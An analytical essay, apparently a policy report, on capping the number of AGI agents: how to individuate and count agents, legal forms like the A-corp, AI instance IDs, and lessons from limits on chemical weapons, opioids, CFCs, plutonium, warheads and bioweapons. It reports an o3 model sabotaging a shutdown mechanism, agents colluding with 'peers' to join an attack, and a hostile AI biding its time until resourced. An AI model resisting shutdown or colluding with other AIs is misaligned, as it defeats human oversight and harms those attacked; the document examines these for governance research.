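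The number at risk also depends on whether these systems can be harmed at all. If there is a 1% chance that they can, the expected number of victims is about 2.5 million out of 253 million. But if they all run on similar models, probably either all of them can be harmed or none can, which means a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of 253 million. As with other correlated failures, a smaller or more varied population would make the worst outcome less severe.

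There is also a case for creating no digital minds for now. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* argues that society shows little moral concern for them, and that even people who wanted to treat them well would not know how. It also argues that preventing their creation would be easier than protecting them afterward. Protection might conflict with AI safety, since measures that keep a powerful system under control could also mistreat it. The proposed prevention is temporary, and possible conditions for ending it include better evidence about what digital minds need, institutions that can protect them, and good reason to expect their lives to be positive.

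A companion essay, *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, argues that prevention can be a matter of degree. Governments could tax models that show more signs of moral status, with higher rates for wider deployment, or require developers to get a licence before releasing them. Developers could also look for ways to build equally useful systems without those signs. These measures target the systems most likely to be harmed. A cap on AGI agents is cruder because it treats agents likely to be harmed the same as mere tools, but it could start before anyone knew how to tell them apart.

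Preventing minds from being created is also a moral loss if their lives would have been good. *Digital minds are most of what matters* cites an estimate of around 10^58 future digital minds, on the grounds that resources in space are easier to turn into computers than into habitats for living things, though it warns against taking the number literally. If an extra happy life makes the world better, a permanent cap could be one of the most harmful policies ever adopted. A temporary cap is much easier to defend, because a few decades of delay would remove only a tiny fraction of a future that large. It would still exclude minds that might have had good lives in those decades, and an institution powerful enough to enforce a cap might be slow to lift it.

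### When fewer agents would be worse

A cap can also make the remaining agents more dangerous. *AGIs as collectives* says that a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. If the same is true of AGIs, one very capable agent might do what a million weaker ones could not, such as design a weapon that none of them understood well enough to create.

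Operators would have a reason to build that agent. The earlier formula for the number of agents, N = C / c, also gives the computing available to each one, c = C / N. A million agents sharing 10²¹ FLOP/s get 10¹⁵ each. If a cap reduces the number to a thousand but leaves the hardware unchanged, each can have 10¹⁸, a thousand times as much. More computing doesn't always make an agent more capable, but a company that could not run more agents would try to make better use of those it had.

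A population cap therefore needs a capability limit beside it, since even a cap of one would be too high if a single agent could cause a disaster. Alongside that limit, the cap is most useful when agents could pool what they find and nobody can reliably keep them apart, when a large share of them run on the same weights, or when the volume of their work is the problem. It also has some use while nobody knows whether the agents can be harmed.

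A low cap would also conflict with Salmi's democracy, which relies on having enough independent agents that none can dominate. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want to keep the agent population diverse and stop any one agent, owner or group from gathering too much power. If only 1,000 agents could run worldwide, the richest two or three companies might buy the right to run all of them, creating the concentration of power that the cap was supposed to prevent.

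A large population does not guarantee plurality either. Nearly all of the roughly 1,200 agents on the ExploitGym message board ran on one model, and METR found that they had a general inclination to help their "peers". Some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack, so a second model from the same developer was not much of a check. A limit on each lineage could preserve more variety than a low total. If the cap were one million agents and each lineage were limited to 10% of it, or 100,000 agents, operators would need at least ten lineages to reach the cap. One company could control all ten, however, so the limit would have to apply to owners too.

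## What would count as one agent?

A cap of one million agents, or 100,000 per lineage, needs a rule for when to count a new agent. Software agents can copy, split and merge, so the rule must define where one agent ends and another begins, which philosophers call the problem of individuation. Different rules can produce vastly different totals.

Arbel and colleagues open *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A householder lets a Claude assistant speed up a slow internet connection, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some test the network and others consult a service built on GPT-7, while a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the home's automation, coordinates with them. The job takes twenty minutes. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the house has been using a defence contractor's network.

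By then the Qwens no longer exist. A "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" that nobody recognises made one of the new connections. MeshBoost, a network-mapping service that the Qwens consulted, claims that its AIs only passed on data from users.

The eighteen Claudes could count as one agent, since they began as identical copies and worked on the same job, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The question is harder for a long-running agent, which may receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original is left. Looking inside the models can't settle it, because researchers can't yet read an agent's goals from its weights. Two instances may also behave alike while pursuing different goals.

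### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity, one of two problems that Arbel and colleagues separate, means tying each act of an AI to a person or company that can answer for it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Some users will try to prevent this link, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

Thick identity distinguishes the agents themselves by sorting them into lasting units with consistent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this too, because owners can't review every decision their agents make. If a Wal-Mart employee commits a murder, punishing only Wal-Mart would make little sense, since the employee was in the best position to prevent it. They want the law to be able to penalise an AI agent directly as well, for example by taking money it needs for its goals.

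A penalty works only if it reaches the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, punishing either one alone also fails, so the law has to treat the pair as a single agent. The law should therefore decide what counts as one agent by looking at goals rather than bodies or files.

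There is a little evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models may extend concern for themselves to their copies. That is possible, but the warning also made the shutdown sound more serious, which could explain some of the increase.

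A regulator enforcing a population cap could use thin identity to determine whom to fine for exceeding the cap, but not whether it had been exceeded. Thick identity would let the regulator count agents, but a million copies that share all their goals would count as one. That is sensible if the concern is a united group seizing power, but not if the concern is wages, since a million bookkeepers push them down whether or not they share goals.

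### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that should make the boundaries between agents emerge, rather than looking for those boundaries directly. People own an A-corp and AIs run it. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and its owners have to disclose who they are.

An AI manager controls the A-corp through a secret digital key, which it uses to sign the company's actions. It can also issue tokens with narrower powers. In the home-network story, one copy of Claude might get a token to inspect the settings but not change them, and another might get a token to spend up to $100. A bank would check the token against a public registry without knowing which copy presented it. After an accident, investigators could trace the token to the key and then to the human owner. This is a good solution to thin identity,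 and websites already use similar technology to prove their identity.

The argument for thick identity depends on scarcity. Agents need resources, above all compute, to achieve anything, and the A-corp would be their legal means of holding those resources. The law would treat every act signed with the key as the A-corp's own, so a manager that gave the key to the wrong AI would lose the money with no legal remedy. The manager should therefore give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals. Suppose one Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second compare prices for a car to the airport, but not buy plane tickets.

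An A-corp's managers will sometimes trust the wrong AIs. When that happens, Arbel and colleagues expect the rival AIs inside the A-corp to spend its money on conflicting goals until it can no longer pay for compute. The A-corps that survive should be the ones that act like single agents, and the threat of having to pay damages should then make them careful.

Ordinary companies control their staff for much the same reasons, so the argument plausibly describes how an A-corp would manage itself. It is less convincing as a way to tell where one agent ends. Bankruptcy removes only companies that run out of money, so a rich owner could keep a badly divided A-corp going for years. The AIs also need some assurance that they will get to use the money. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all the assets as dividends, though they think some owners would let productive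 AIs spend a share on their own goals.

Limited liability weakens the incentive further, because an A-corp can't lose more than it has. Suppose an A-corp with $10,000 could earn another $5,000 by taking a shortcut that has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the A-corp risks only its $10,000 and the $5,000 gain, so its expected loss is $1,500 and the shortcut is profitable. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue the owner personally if an A-corp had too little capital, and they are open to stricter liability if it proves necessary.

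They raise and answer three objections. One is that they treat software as if it had human desires and fears. They reply that, for incentives to work, an agent only has to change its behaviour when the costs change. This is enough to defend the idea of incentives, but it doesn't show that agents will respond reliably to a lawsuit months away.

Another objection is that a hostile AI might behave well until it had enough resources to stop doing so. Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp's wealth is at least visible, so it can be legally seized, and that other A-corps would want to defend a system they profit from. But if most A-corps ran on the same model, the defenders might turn hostile at the same time.

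The remaining objection is that successful A-corps could come to own much of the economy and leave people with little influence. Arbel and colleagues point out that the profits might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Such a tax addresses the loss of income better than the loss of influence, since it depends on voters still having the power to impose it.

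The article also says earlier that it will address internal dysfunction and criminals who switch identities, but its replies cover neither. Identity-switching matters most for a cap because an operator that had used up its allowance could start again under a new name.

Even an A-corp that worked perfectly would not limit the number of agents. Its main attraction is that nobody outside has to know how many AIs it contains. Arbel and colleagues argue that copying has a cost, since each new copy uses assets the others could have used. But that only discourages copies that earn less than they cost to run, so a profitable A-corp would keep adding copies that earn more.

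### An ID for each instance

An A-corp's credentials show which company acted. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more specific label for each instance of an AI system, like the tail number on an aircraft. Part of the ID is the same for every instance of a system, and the rest is unique to each instance. The ID can also link to safety information, past incidents, and the instances that created this one or were created by it.

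Chan and colleagues define an instance by its initial user and its history of interaction. A continuous chat is one instance, but if the user asks for a different answer and continues both versions of the conversation, each branch should get its own ID. Merging two instances creates another, because the original two can continue. Suppose a conversation splits into two branches, and the user merges them but also continues each one separately. Three instances are then active, but the register has issued four IDs because the original conversation also had one. A saved conversation keeps its ID when the user reloads it, so a register would also list many instances that were not running.

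The links between IDs would be especially useful for a limit on each lineage. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts sub-agents with several AI companies and directs them to make scam phone calls. Investigators use the sub-agents' IDs to trace them back to the original agent and its user. A model given extra training, or fine-tuned, would get a new system identifier with a link to its predecessor, so a developer could not escape a lineage limit by adjusting a few weights.

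People could still break the chain by pasting an old conversation into a new session, or by writing a program that combines two hosted instances without either company noticing. Someone running a model on their own hardware might not issue IDs at all. Catching pasted conversations could mean searching users' messages for similarities, which Chan and colleagues consider invasive and perhaps justified only when the stakes are high. They recommend limited experiments, and would still let agents without IDs use online services. A cap on agents would have to be stricter, because operators could otherwise hide extra agents by not registering them.

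IDs also need to be tied to real people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding and compares it to a car's licence plate. Without it, one person can pose as many people. The paper mentions a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and using fake accounts to stream it. If every user were allowed ten agents, a person with a hundred false identities could have a thousand.

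### Which instances are agents

A regulator would also have to decide which programs count as agents. A translation tool and an assistant that works alone for days may use the same model. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes measuring agency separately from intelligence, using three properties: how firmly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it can proceed without supervision, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks.

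The measurements would come from probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. A matching control would strengthen or weaken the pattern. If h is the activity at one layer of the model and v is the direction associated with persistence, the system replaces h with

h + αv

and adjusts α until the probe's reading reaches the chosen level. Each of the three properties would have its own slider, running from −1 to 1. Earlier researchers used similar controls to change a chatbot's assumptions about a user's age or education, but the agency sliders remain a proposal that still needs testing.

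If the probes worked, a regulator could require permits only above a certain level of agency. But the probes would examine the model, while much of an agent's persistence can come from its harness. A harness that repeats the goal after every step could keep a model working for days even if the model scored low on persistence. An agency score might help a regulator decide which instances to count, but the regulator would still need another way to count them.

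### Six ways to count the same story

The home-network story leaves some details open, so counting the agents requires some assumptions. Suppose there are five Qwens, and that the GPT-7 service, Alexa and MeshBoost each use one instance. Suppose also that the unrecognised Claude is separate from the other eighteen, that each Qwen needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and that every other instance needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

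| Unit | Count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | 3 to 6 | Alexa, MeshBoost and the unrecognised Claude may have their own models |
| Running instance | 27 | Every copy counts equally |
| Persistent agent with its own memory | 2 to 4 | The assistant and Alexa last beyond the job, and MeshBoost's AI and the unrecognised Claude may |
| Legal entity | 2 to 5 | The household and MeshBoost are separate, and the others may be |
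| Robot body | 0 | None of the agents has one |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of compute | 22.1 | 22 large instances, plus 0.1 for the Qwens |

A set of weights is the best unit for finding agents that are likely to fail together. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so it would be easy to keep a list of the original models, although not to track every modified version of an open model. But a cap on sets of weights would not limit mass production, because a company could run all its agents on one set.

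The number of running instances is closest to what people mean by the number of agents. A large company could count them easily because it starts the sessions itself. It could also evade the limit by giving one session several jobs or by running its agents in turns. If ten agents each ran for six seconds of every minute, only one would be running at a time. A permit tied to one instance for a whole day would stop the company from rotating agents, but not from combining jobs. Counting chips would not reveal either practice, since each chip can serve many instances.

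For many owners, "my agent" means something that remembers them from one day to the next, whichever instance is running. Counting each persistent agent with its own memory as one agent fits that idea, and this unit also matters if agents have interests that a shutdown could harm. It is probably the most expensive unit to administer, because inspectors would have to look at private memories and decide how much change makes a new agent. An operator could avoid the count by deleting memories every night, or by putting a thousand agents' memories in one database and calling them one agent.

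Legal entities are much easier to list, since governments already keep company registers, but one entity can run a million agents. A limit on each entity would encourage owners to split their agents among more entities. Arbel and colleagues doubt that A-corps would multiply without good reason, because each has to pay for registration and capital, and they note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries. But a cap would give owners a reason to create more A-corps. If each A-corp could run 1,000 agents and cost $500 to set up, an operator could get permission for a million agents for $500,000, or 50 cents each. The regulator would have to count the agents in all A-corps with the same owner together.

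Robot bodies would probably be the simplest to count. Each could carry a serial number, and a system like vehicle registration could record who owned it. However, one remote agent might control a hundred bodies, or many agents might take turns using the same one. The count would also miss agents that work only through software.

Counting a fixed amount of compute as one agent avoids the question of where one agent ends. Splitting an agent in two or forming a new company doesn't create more compute. The regulator would need meters and inspections, but no theory of identity. It would still have to choose between peak and average use. The 22.1 units in the story run for twenty minutes, which averages about 0.3 units over a full day. The regulator would also need to separate compute used for agents from compute used for other work, such as training models or forecasting the weather, and operators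 would have an incentive to mislabel their work.

### What could support a cap

Compute is the strongest basis for a general cap, because an operator can't get more of it by renaming or dividing its agents. A second limit could apply to running instances at large companies, which already track sessions. Robot bodies could support a separate cap on physical agents. There are too few sets of weights and legal entities for counting them to limit the total, but the counts could show how much of it belonged to one lineage or owner. Persistent agents are suitable only for a register, at least until someone finds a reliable way to tell them apart.

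A permit could therefore cover a fixed amount of compute and name the legal owner, and a register could record which instances use that compute and which models they came from. In the story, the company running the assistant would need 18 permits for Claude and its copies, but it would not have to prove whether they were one agent or 18.

As software improved, the compute covered by each permit could run more agents, so the regulator would have to keep reducing that amount, much as Keep the Future Human proposes lowering its limit on computation.

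## What have numerical limits on other dangerous technologies achieved?

Governments have set numerical limits on nerve agents, opioids, ozone-destroying gases, plutonium and nuclear warheads, and have banned biological weapons without a numerical limit. The results of these six regimes range from near-complete success to outright failure. The controls on chemicals, opioids and ozone-destroying gases most resemble a cap on the number of AGI agents, because people had good reasons to make all three.

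### One tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists. The first, Schedule 1, contains the worst of them, such as sarin and mustard gas. The treaty permits small amounts of even these chemicals because they have a few legitimate uses. Laboratories test gas masks against real agents, and one of the nitrogen mustards is a cancer drug.

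The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limits each state to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time. A state may also acquire no more than one tonne in any year, whether through production, imports or withdrawals from old weapons stocks. It must need the chemicals for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and it may have only as much as the purpose justifies. The negotiators wrote the one-tonne limit into the treaty, so no agency sets it each year.

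The two one-tonne limits cover different risks, because one restricts how much a state holds at any time and the other how much it acquires in a year. A state that made a tonne in January, used it up by June and made another by December would meet the first limit but break the second. A population cap on AGI agents resembles the limit on holdings, since it restricts how many run at once. A cap of one million would not stop an operator from running one million agents in the morning and a different million in the afternoon.

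The treaty also restricts equipment. A state normally has to make its Schedule 1 chemicals at a single small facility, on production lines that can't run continuously. Each vessel there can hold at most 100 litres, and all of them together about 500 litres. Some other facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare it. An inspector who finds a 5,000-litre vessel at the small facility has therefore found a violation, even if the vessel is empty. The equivalent for AGI agents would be a limit on computing capacity.

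The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. At least 90 days before each year begins, states tell it what they plan to make. Within 90 days after the year ends, they report what they made and the largest amount they stored at any time. Inspectors then visit the facilities and use monitoring instruments on site.

OPCW inspectors have few places to watch. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists only 24 states that declared planned activity at Schedule 1 facilities for 2026. If all 24 used their full one-tonne allowance, they would hold 24 tonnes in total. By comparison, states that joined the treaty declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which they had to destroy and finished destroying in 2023, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. However, 21 of the 90 states with chemical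 activities to declare for 2024 missed the deadline.

Syria is the Chemical Weapons Convention's worst failure. It joined in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes under international supervision. But OPCW (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the Syrian programme, and that its staff have visited 20 of them since March 2025. A separate note by OPCW (2026) lists four reports, issued between 2020 and January 2026, that attribute chemical attacks to the Syrian state, including some that took place years after it joined.

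The one-tonne limit played little part in this. Inspectors can weigh what a state shows them, but Syria seems to have kept part of its programme at sites it never declared. A regulator of AGI agents would have the same problem with data centres it didn't know about.

The list of chemicals also went out of date. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), member states first amended it in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. This was 22 years after the treaty took effect, and a year after an unlisted nerve agent of the Novichok type poisoned several people in England. Using such an agent as a weapon was always illegal, but the one-tonne limit and the declarations did not cover it. Chemistry changes slowly enough for a treaty to survive that delay, but a definition of an AGI agent written in 2004 would be of no use now.

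### A quota that grew with demand

Governments control medical opioids with numerical limits that change every year. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, each country estimates how many kilograms of each drug its patients and scientists will need. It sends these estimates to the International Narcotics Control Board, whose 13 members do not represent governments. If a country sends no estimate, the Board can make one for it. The total a country manufactures and imports may not exceed its estimated needs, with allowances for exports and stocks. Any excess is subtracted from the next year's total.

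The Board also compares trade records. If one country reports exporting 100 kilograms of morphine and the buyer reports importing 80, the two countries have to explain the difference. This makes it hard to divert large amounts from legal international trade. The estimates don't limit heroin, because its makers don't file reports. The Board also can't lower a government's estimate without that government's consent, so a country that prescribes too much can set itself a high limit.

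The United States did roughly that. Its Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets an annual production quota for each controlled drug and divides it among the manufacturers. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) gives the quotas for oxycodone, the opioid in OxyContin. The National Center for Health Statistics' tables, *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 1999–2017*, give the number of overdose deaths.

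| Year | Oxycodone quota, kg | Deaths involving any opioid | Deaths involving natural and semisynthetic opioids, such as oxycodone | Deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, such as fentanyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 | 11,920 | 4,416 | 1,295 |
| 2013 | 153,750 | 25,052 | 11,346 | 3,105 |
| 2016 | 139,150 | 42,249 | 14,487 | 19,413 |
| 2017 | 101,500 | 47,600 | 14,495 | 28,466 |

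A death that involved two kinds of opioid appears in both of the last two columns.

From 2002 to 2013 the oxycodone production quota rose by 346%, while opioid deaths slightly more than doubled. The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department slams DEA for allowing dramatic oxycodone production increase* (2019) wrongly reports a 400% increase, because the 2013 quota was more than 400% *of* the 2002 quota. The inspector general's review makes a larger error. It says the rate of opioid overdose deaths grew by 8% a year up to 2013 and 71% a year after that, but NCHS (2018) gives those figures for synthetic opioids other than methadone. For all opioids, growth works out at about 7% a year up to 2013 and 17% a year after that, so deaths did accelerate, but far less than the review claims.

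These numbers show that the quota no longer restricted production, but they don't prove that it caused the deaths, since a quota permits production without requiring it. The quota may even have helped the manufacturers. WTTW News' *Watchdog Finds DEA was 'Slow to Respond' to Opioid Epidemic* (2019) describes court filings in which drugmakers said they had kept increasing production because the DEA said they should. A cap on AGI agents that rose every year to meet demand would give AI companies the same defence.

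The DEA, which set the quotas, doesn't make or sell drugs, so it was formally independent. But its rules required it to estimate need from past sales, current stocks and the amounts manufacturers requested, so when doctors prescribed too much, the excess was counted as medical need. According to WTTW News, the DEA had told congressional auditors that it was difficult to set a limit that met legitimate needs and also restrained abuse. It could already consider "any relevant factor", but it didn't write diversion, the movement of legal drugs to illegal buyers, into the quota rules until 2018.

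The DEA also knew too little about where the drugs went. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report suspicious orders, but the DEA's central database held reports from only eight of them. The agency often waited a year for complete sales data. Some 1.7 million doctors, pharmacies and companies had a DEA registration, and any that lost it could reapply the next day.

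The DEA began trimming the oxycodone quota in 2014 and cut it sharply in 2017, by 25% according to the inspector general or 27% based on the figures in the table. That year, deaths in the group that includes oxycodone stayed almost level, while deaths from synthetic opioids rose by about 9,000. *Drug and Opioid-Involved Overdose Deaths*, an analysis from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, attributes the wave of deaths since 2013 largely to illegally made fentanyl. Fentanyl was spreading well before 2017, so the quota cut should not be blamed for that wave. The case shows how little a production quota can do once unlicensed producers supply much of the market.

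### Cutting CFCs to zero

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were excellent refrigerants until chemists found that they destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of them each country may produce and consume. Since nobody could meter every refrigerator, the treaty defines consumption by a sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Each tonne counts according to the damage it does. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of CFC-113 count as 80. A country can choose which CFCs to give up first, as long as the weighted total falls. A compute-based cap on AGI agents would work similarly, because an agent that used ten times as much compute would take up ten times as much of the allowance.

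The parties to the Montreal Protocol set the limits on CFCs, with advice from panels of scientists and engineers. They first agreed to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels and halve them by the late 1990s. As the scientific findings became more worrying and replacements appeared, they brought the dates forward. Industrial countries ended nearly all production and consumption by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for by richer countries covered much of their extra costs. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. The parties can tighten an existing schedule by a vote that binds all of them, without each country having to ratify a new treaty.

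No limit on a dangerous technology has a better record than the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying substances. Countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. According to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The treaty achieved this without an international inspection body. Countries report their own figures, and scientists measure the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced a large part of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists can detect a hidden factory from another country because CFCs mix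 throughout the atmosphere, but AGI agents leave no such trace.

The availability of substitutes probably mattered even more. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and many of them could sell the replacements. Consumers could still buy refrigerators. One group of replacements, hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce those too. Limiting CFCs had increased the use of hydrofluorocarbons, much as a cap on the number of agents could lead operators to build fewer but more capable ones.

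### Counting plutonium

The best-known number in nuclear safeguards, 8 kilograms of plutonium, is used to plan inspections. It doesn't limit how much a country may own, which can be many tonnes if the plutonium is for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls 8 kilograms a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for material lost in manufacturing. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much material, and for fresh plutonium it aims to do so within about a month.

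The inspectors work much like auditors. For each plant and period they calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − final stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero. Real measurements have errors, and in a large plant even a small percentage error can be a lot of material. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and frequent visits. A cap on AGI agents would face the same problem, since a 1% error in counting ten million agents is 100,000 agents.

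The threshold is also outdated. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a modern design could use much less. A similar threshold for AGI agents, such as the amount of compute below which a group could do no serious harm, would become outdated far sooner, because software improves faster than bomb design.

Nuclear safeguards have failed in two ways, by missing a secret weapons programme and by detecting a violation without stopping it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking the material it had declared. The IAEA later developed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places in the countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors' samples in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Detection did not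 force it to comply, and it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Most countries with nuclear power have kept to their agreements, and only a few have gone on to build weapons. It is hard to say how much of this is due to inspection rather than alliances, cost and a lack of interest.

### Counting warheads

The United States and Russia negotiated the 2010 New START treaty, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and heavy bombers. A separate limit of 800 also covered launchers and bombers not in use (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and they also exchanged data and watched each other by satellite.

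The treaty counted warheads by simplified rules. A missile counted for the number of warheads on it, but a heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so fifty bombers able to carry 16 weapons each would add 50 to the total, not 800. The treaty also left out warheads in storage and short-range weapons. The United States and Russia each hold more than 5,000 warheads, so the ceiling covered less than a third of either arsenal. Negotiators accepted these gaps partly because inspectors can check a missile or a bomber on its base far more easily than they can count bombs in a bunker. A count of AGI agents would probably need a similar compromise between what matters most and what outsiders can observe.

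The treaty worked within its terms for about a decade. In the last full exchange of data, in September 2022, the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia 1,549. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and they did not resume after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits.

New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Moscow said it got no answer, VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported in October.

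On 19 November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports a promise of further dialogue but no concrete agreement on nuclear arms. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) says that officials had expected little. The United States wants any new limit to include China, while China, which has just over 600 warheads, wants the other two to make deep cuts first.

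New START shows that two hostile governments can accept the same numerical limit and let each other's inspectors in. It also shows that such a limit can end without being broken. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, but it had an expiry date, and only the two governments it restrained could renew it.

### A ban without a number

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it sets no numerical limit comparable to the one-tonne rule. A laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty also created no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

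The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents, and it secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after senior scientists began to defect in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Talks on adding inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

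A numerical limit alone would not have fixed this, which helps explain why the treaty has none. Bacteria copy themselves, which makes biological weapons the most similar to software of the six technologies. If a culture doubles every hour, and has enough nutrients and a large enough tank, one gram becomes more than a tonne in 20 hours, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A limit of ten grams per country would have been almost meaningless by the next day.

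Any rule that permits "safe" or "beneficial" AGI agents in unlimited numbers would also have the same weakness as the purpose test. The equipment that makes a vaccine can make a weapon, so an outsider has to judge intentions. An inspector looking at a million agents in a data centre would face this problem too, because agents that write payroll software one day could write malware the next.

### The conditions that recur

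Five conditions recur in these records: a unit that outsiders can count, few producers, a substitute for the restricted thing, inspection, and a quota-setter independent of the producers. The entries in the table are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Regime | Countable unit | Few producers | Substitute | Inspection | Independent quota-setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Yes | Yes | Little needed | Yes, at declared sites | Fixed in the treaty |
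| US opioid quotas | Yes | Few makers, many sellers | Partial | Weak | On paper |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reports and air sampling | Partly: states, with expert advice |
| Plutonium | Yes | Yes | Little needed | Yes, at declared sites | Yes |
| Deployed warheads | Yes, with gaps | Two | No | Until 2020 | No |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Little needed | No | No quota |
| AGI agents | Only through compute | For large numbers, yes | Partial and expensive | None yet | None yet |

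Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and each regime had its own advantages. Still, the CFC limits succeeded without inspectors, and the warhead limits held for years although the producers set them themselves. No regime in the table has made a limit work without a countable unit. A substitute seems to be the next most valuable condition, because it reduces the reward for cheating. Where producers gain a great deal from exceeding the limit, the regime has to rely more on inspection and independence.

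For AGI agents, compute can supply the countable unit, though unlike a kilogram it would need regular adjustment.

The second condition currently holds only for very large populations, since few organisations own enough chips to run a million agents, but anyone with suitable hardware can run a few using a model whose weights are public. The American opioid market was similar. It had a few manufacturers and 1.7 million registered handlers, and the DEA lost track of the drugs as they moved down the supply chain. A cap on agents would be more likely to work if it applied to data centres and perhaps to chip makers, as drug quotas apply to manufacturers.

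Substitutes for AGI agents exist, but they are worse than the substitutes for CFCs. An employer could hire people, use narrower software or have a person supervise one agent closely instead of releasing a thousand. Costs rose thirty-fold in the earlier bookkeeping example, far more than they did for refrigerator makers who switched gases. Operators would therefore have a strong and lasting reason to exceed a cap, and governments that wanted cheap labour would have a reason to let them.

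No inspectorate for AGI agents exists yet, though inspectors could at least look for chips, which are physical objects. The record of chemical and nuclear inspection suggests that checking declared sites is easier than finding undeclared ones, where Syria and Iraq cheated.

Keeping AI companies off the board would not be enough to make a regulator independent. The DEA had no drug companies on its board, and its quota still followed the industry's sales. A regulator would repeat this mistake if it used customer orders to decide how many AGI agents the economy "needs". It would need its own information about harm and a duty to use that information when setting the quota. A member society, in which AGIs help make the rules, would have a similar problem, because agents that wanted copies of themselves would be voting on their own quota.

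### Where copying breaks the comparison

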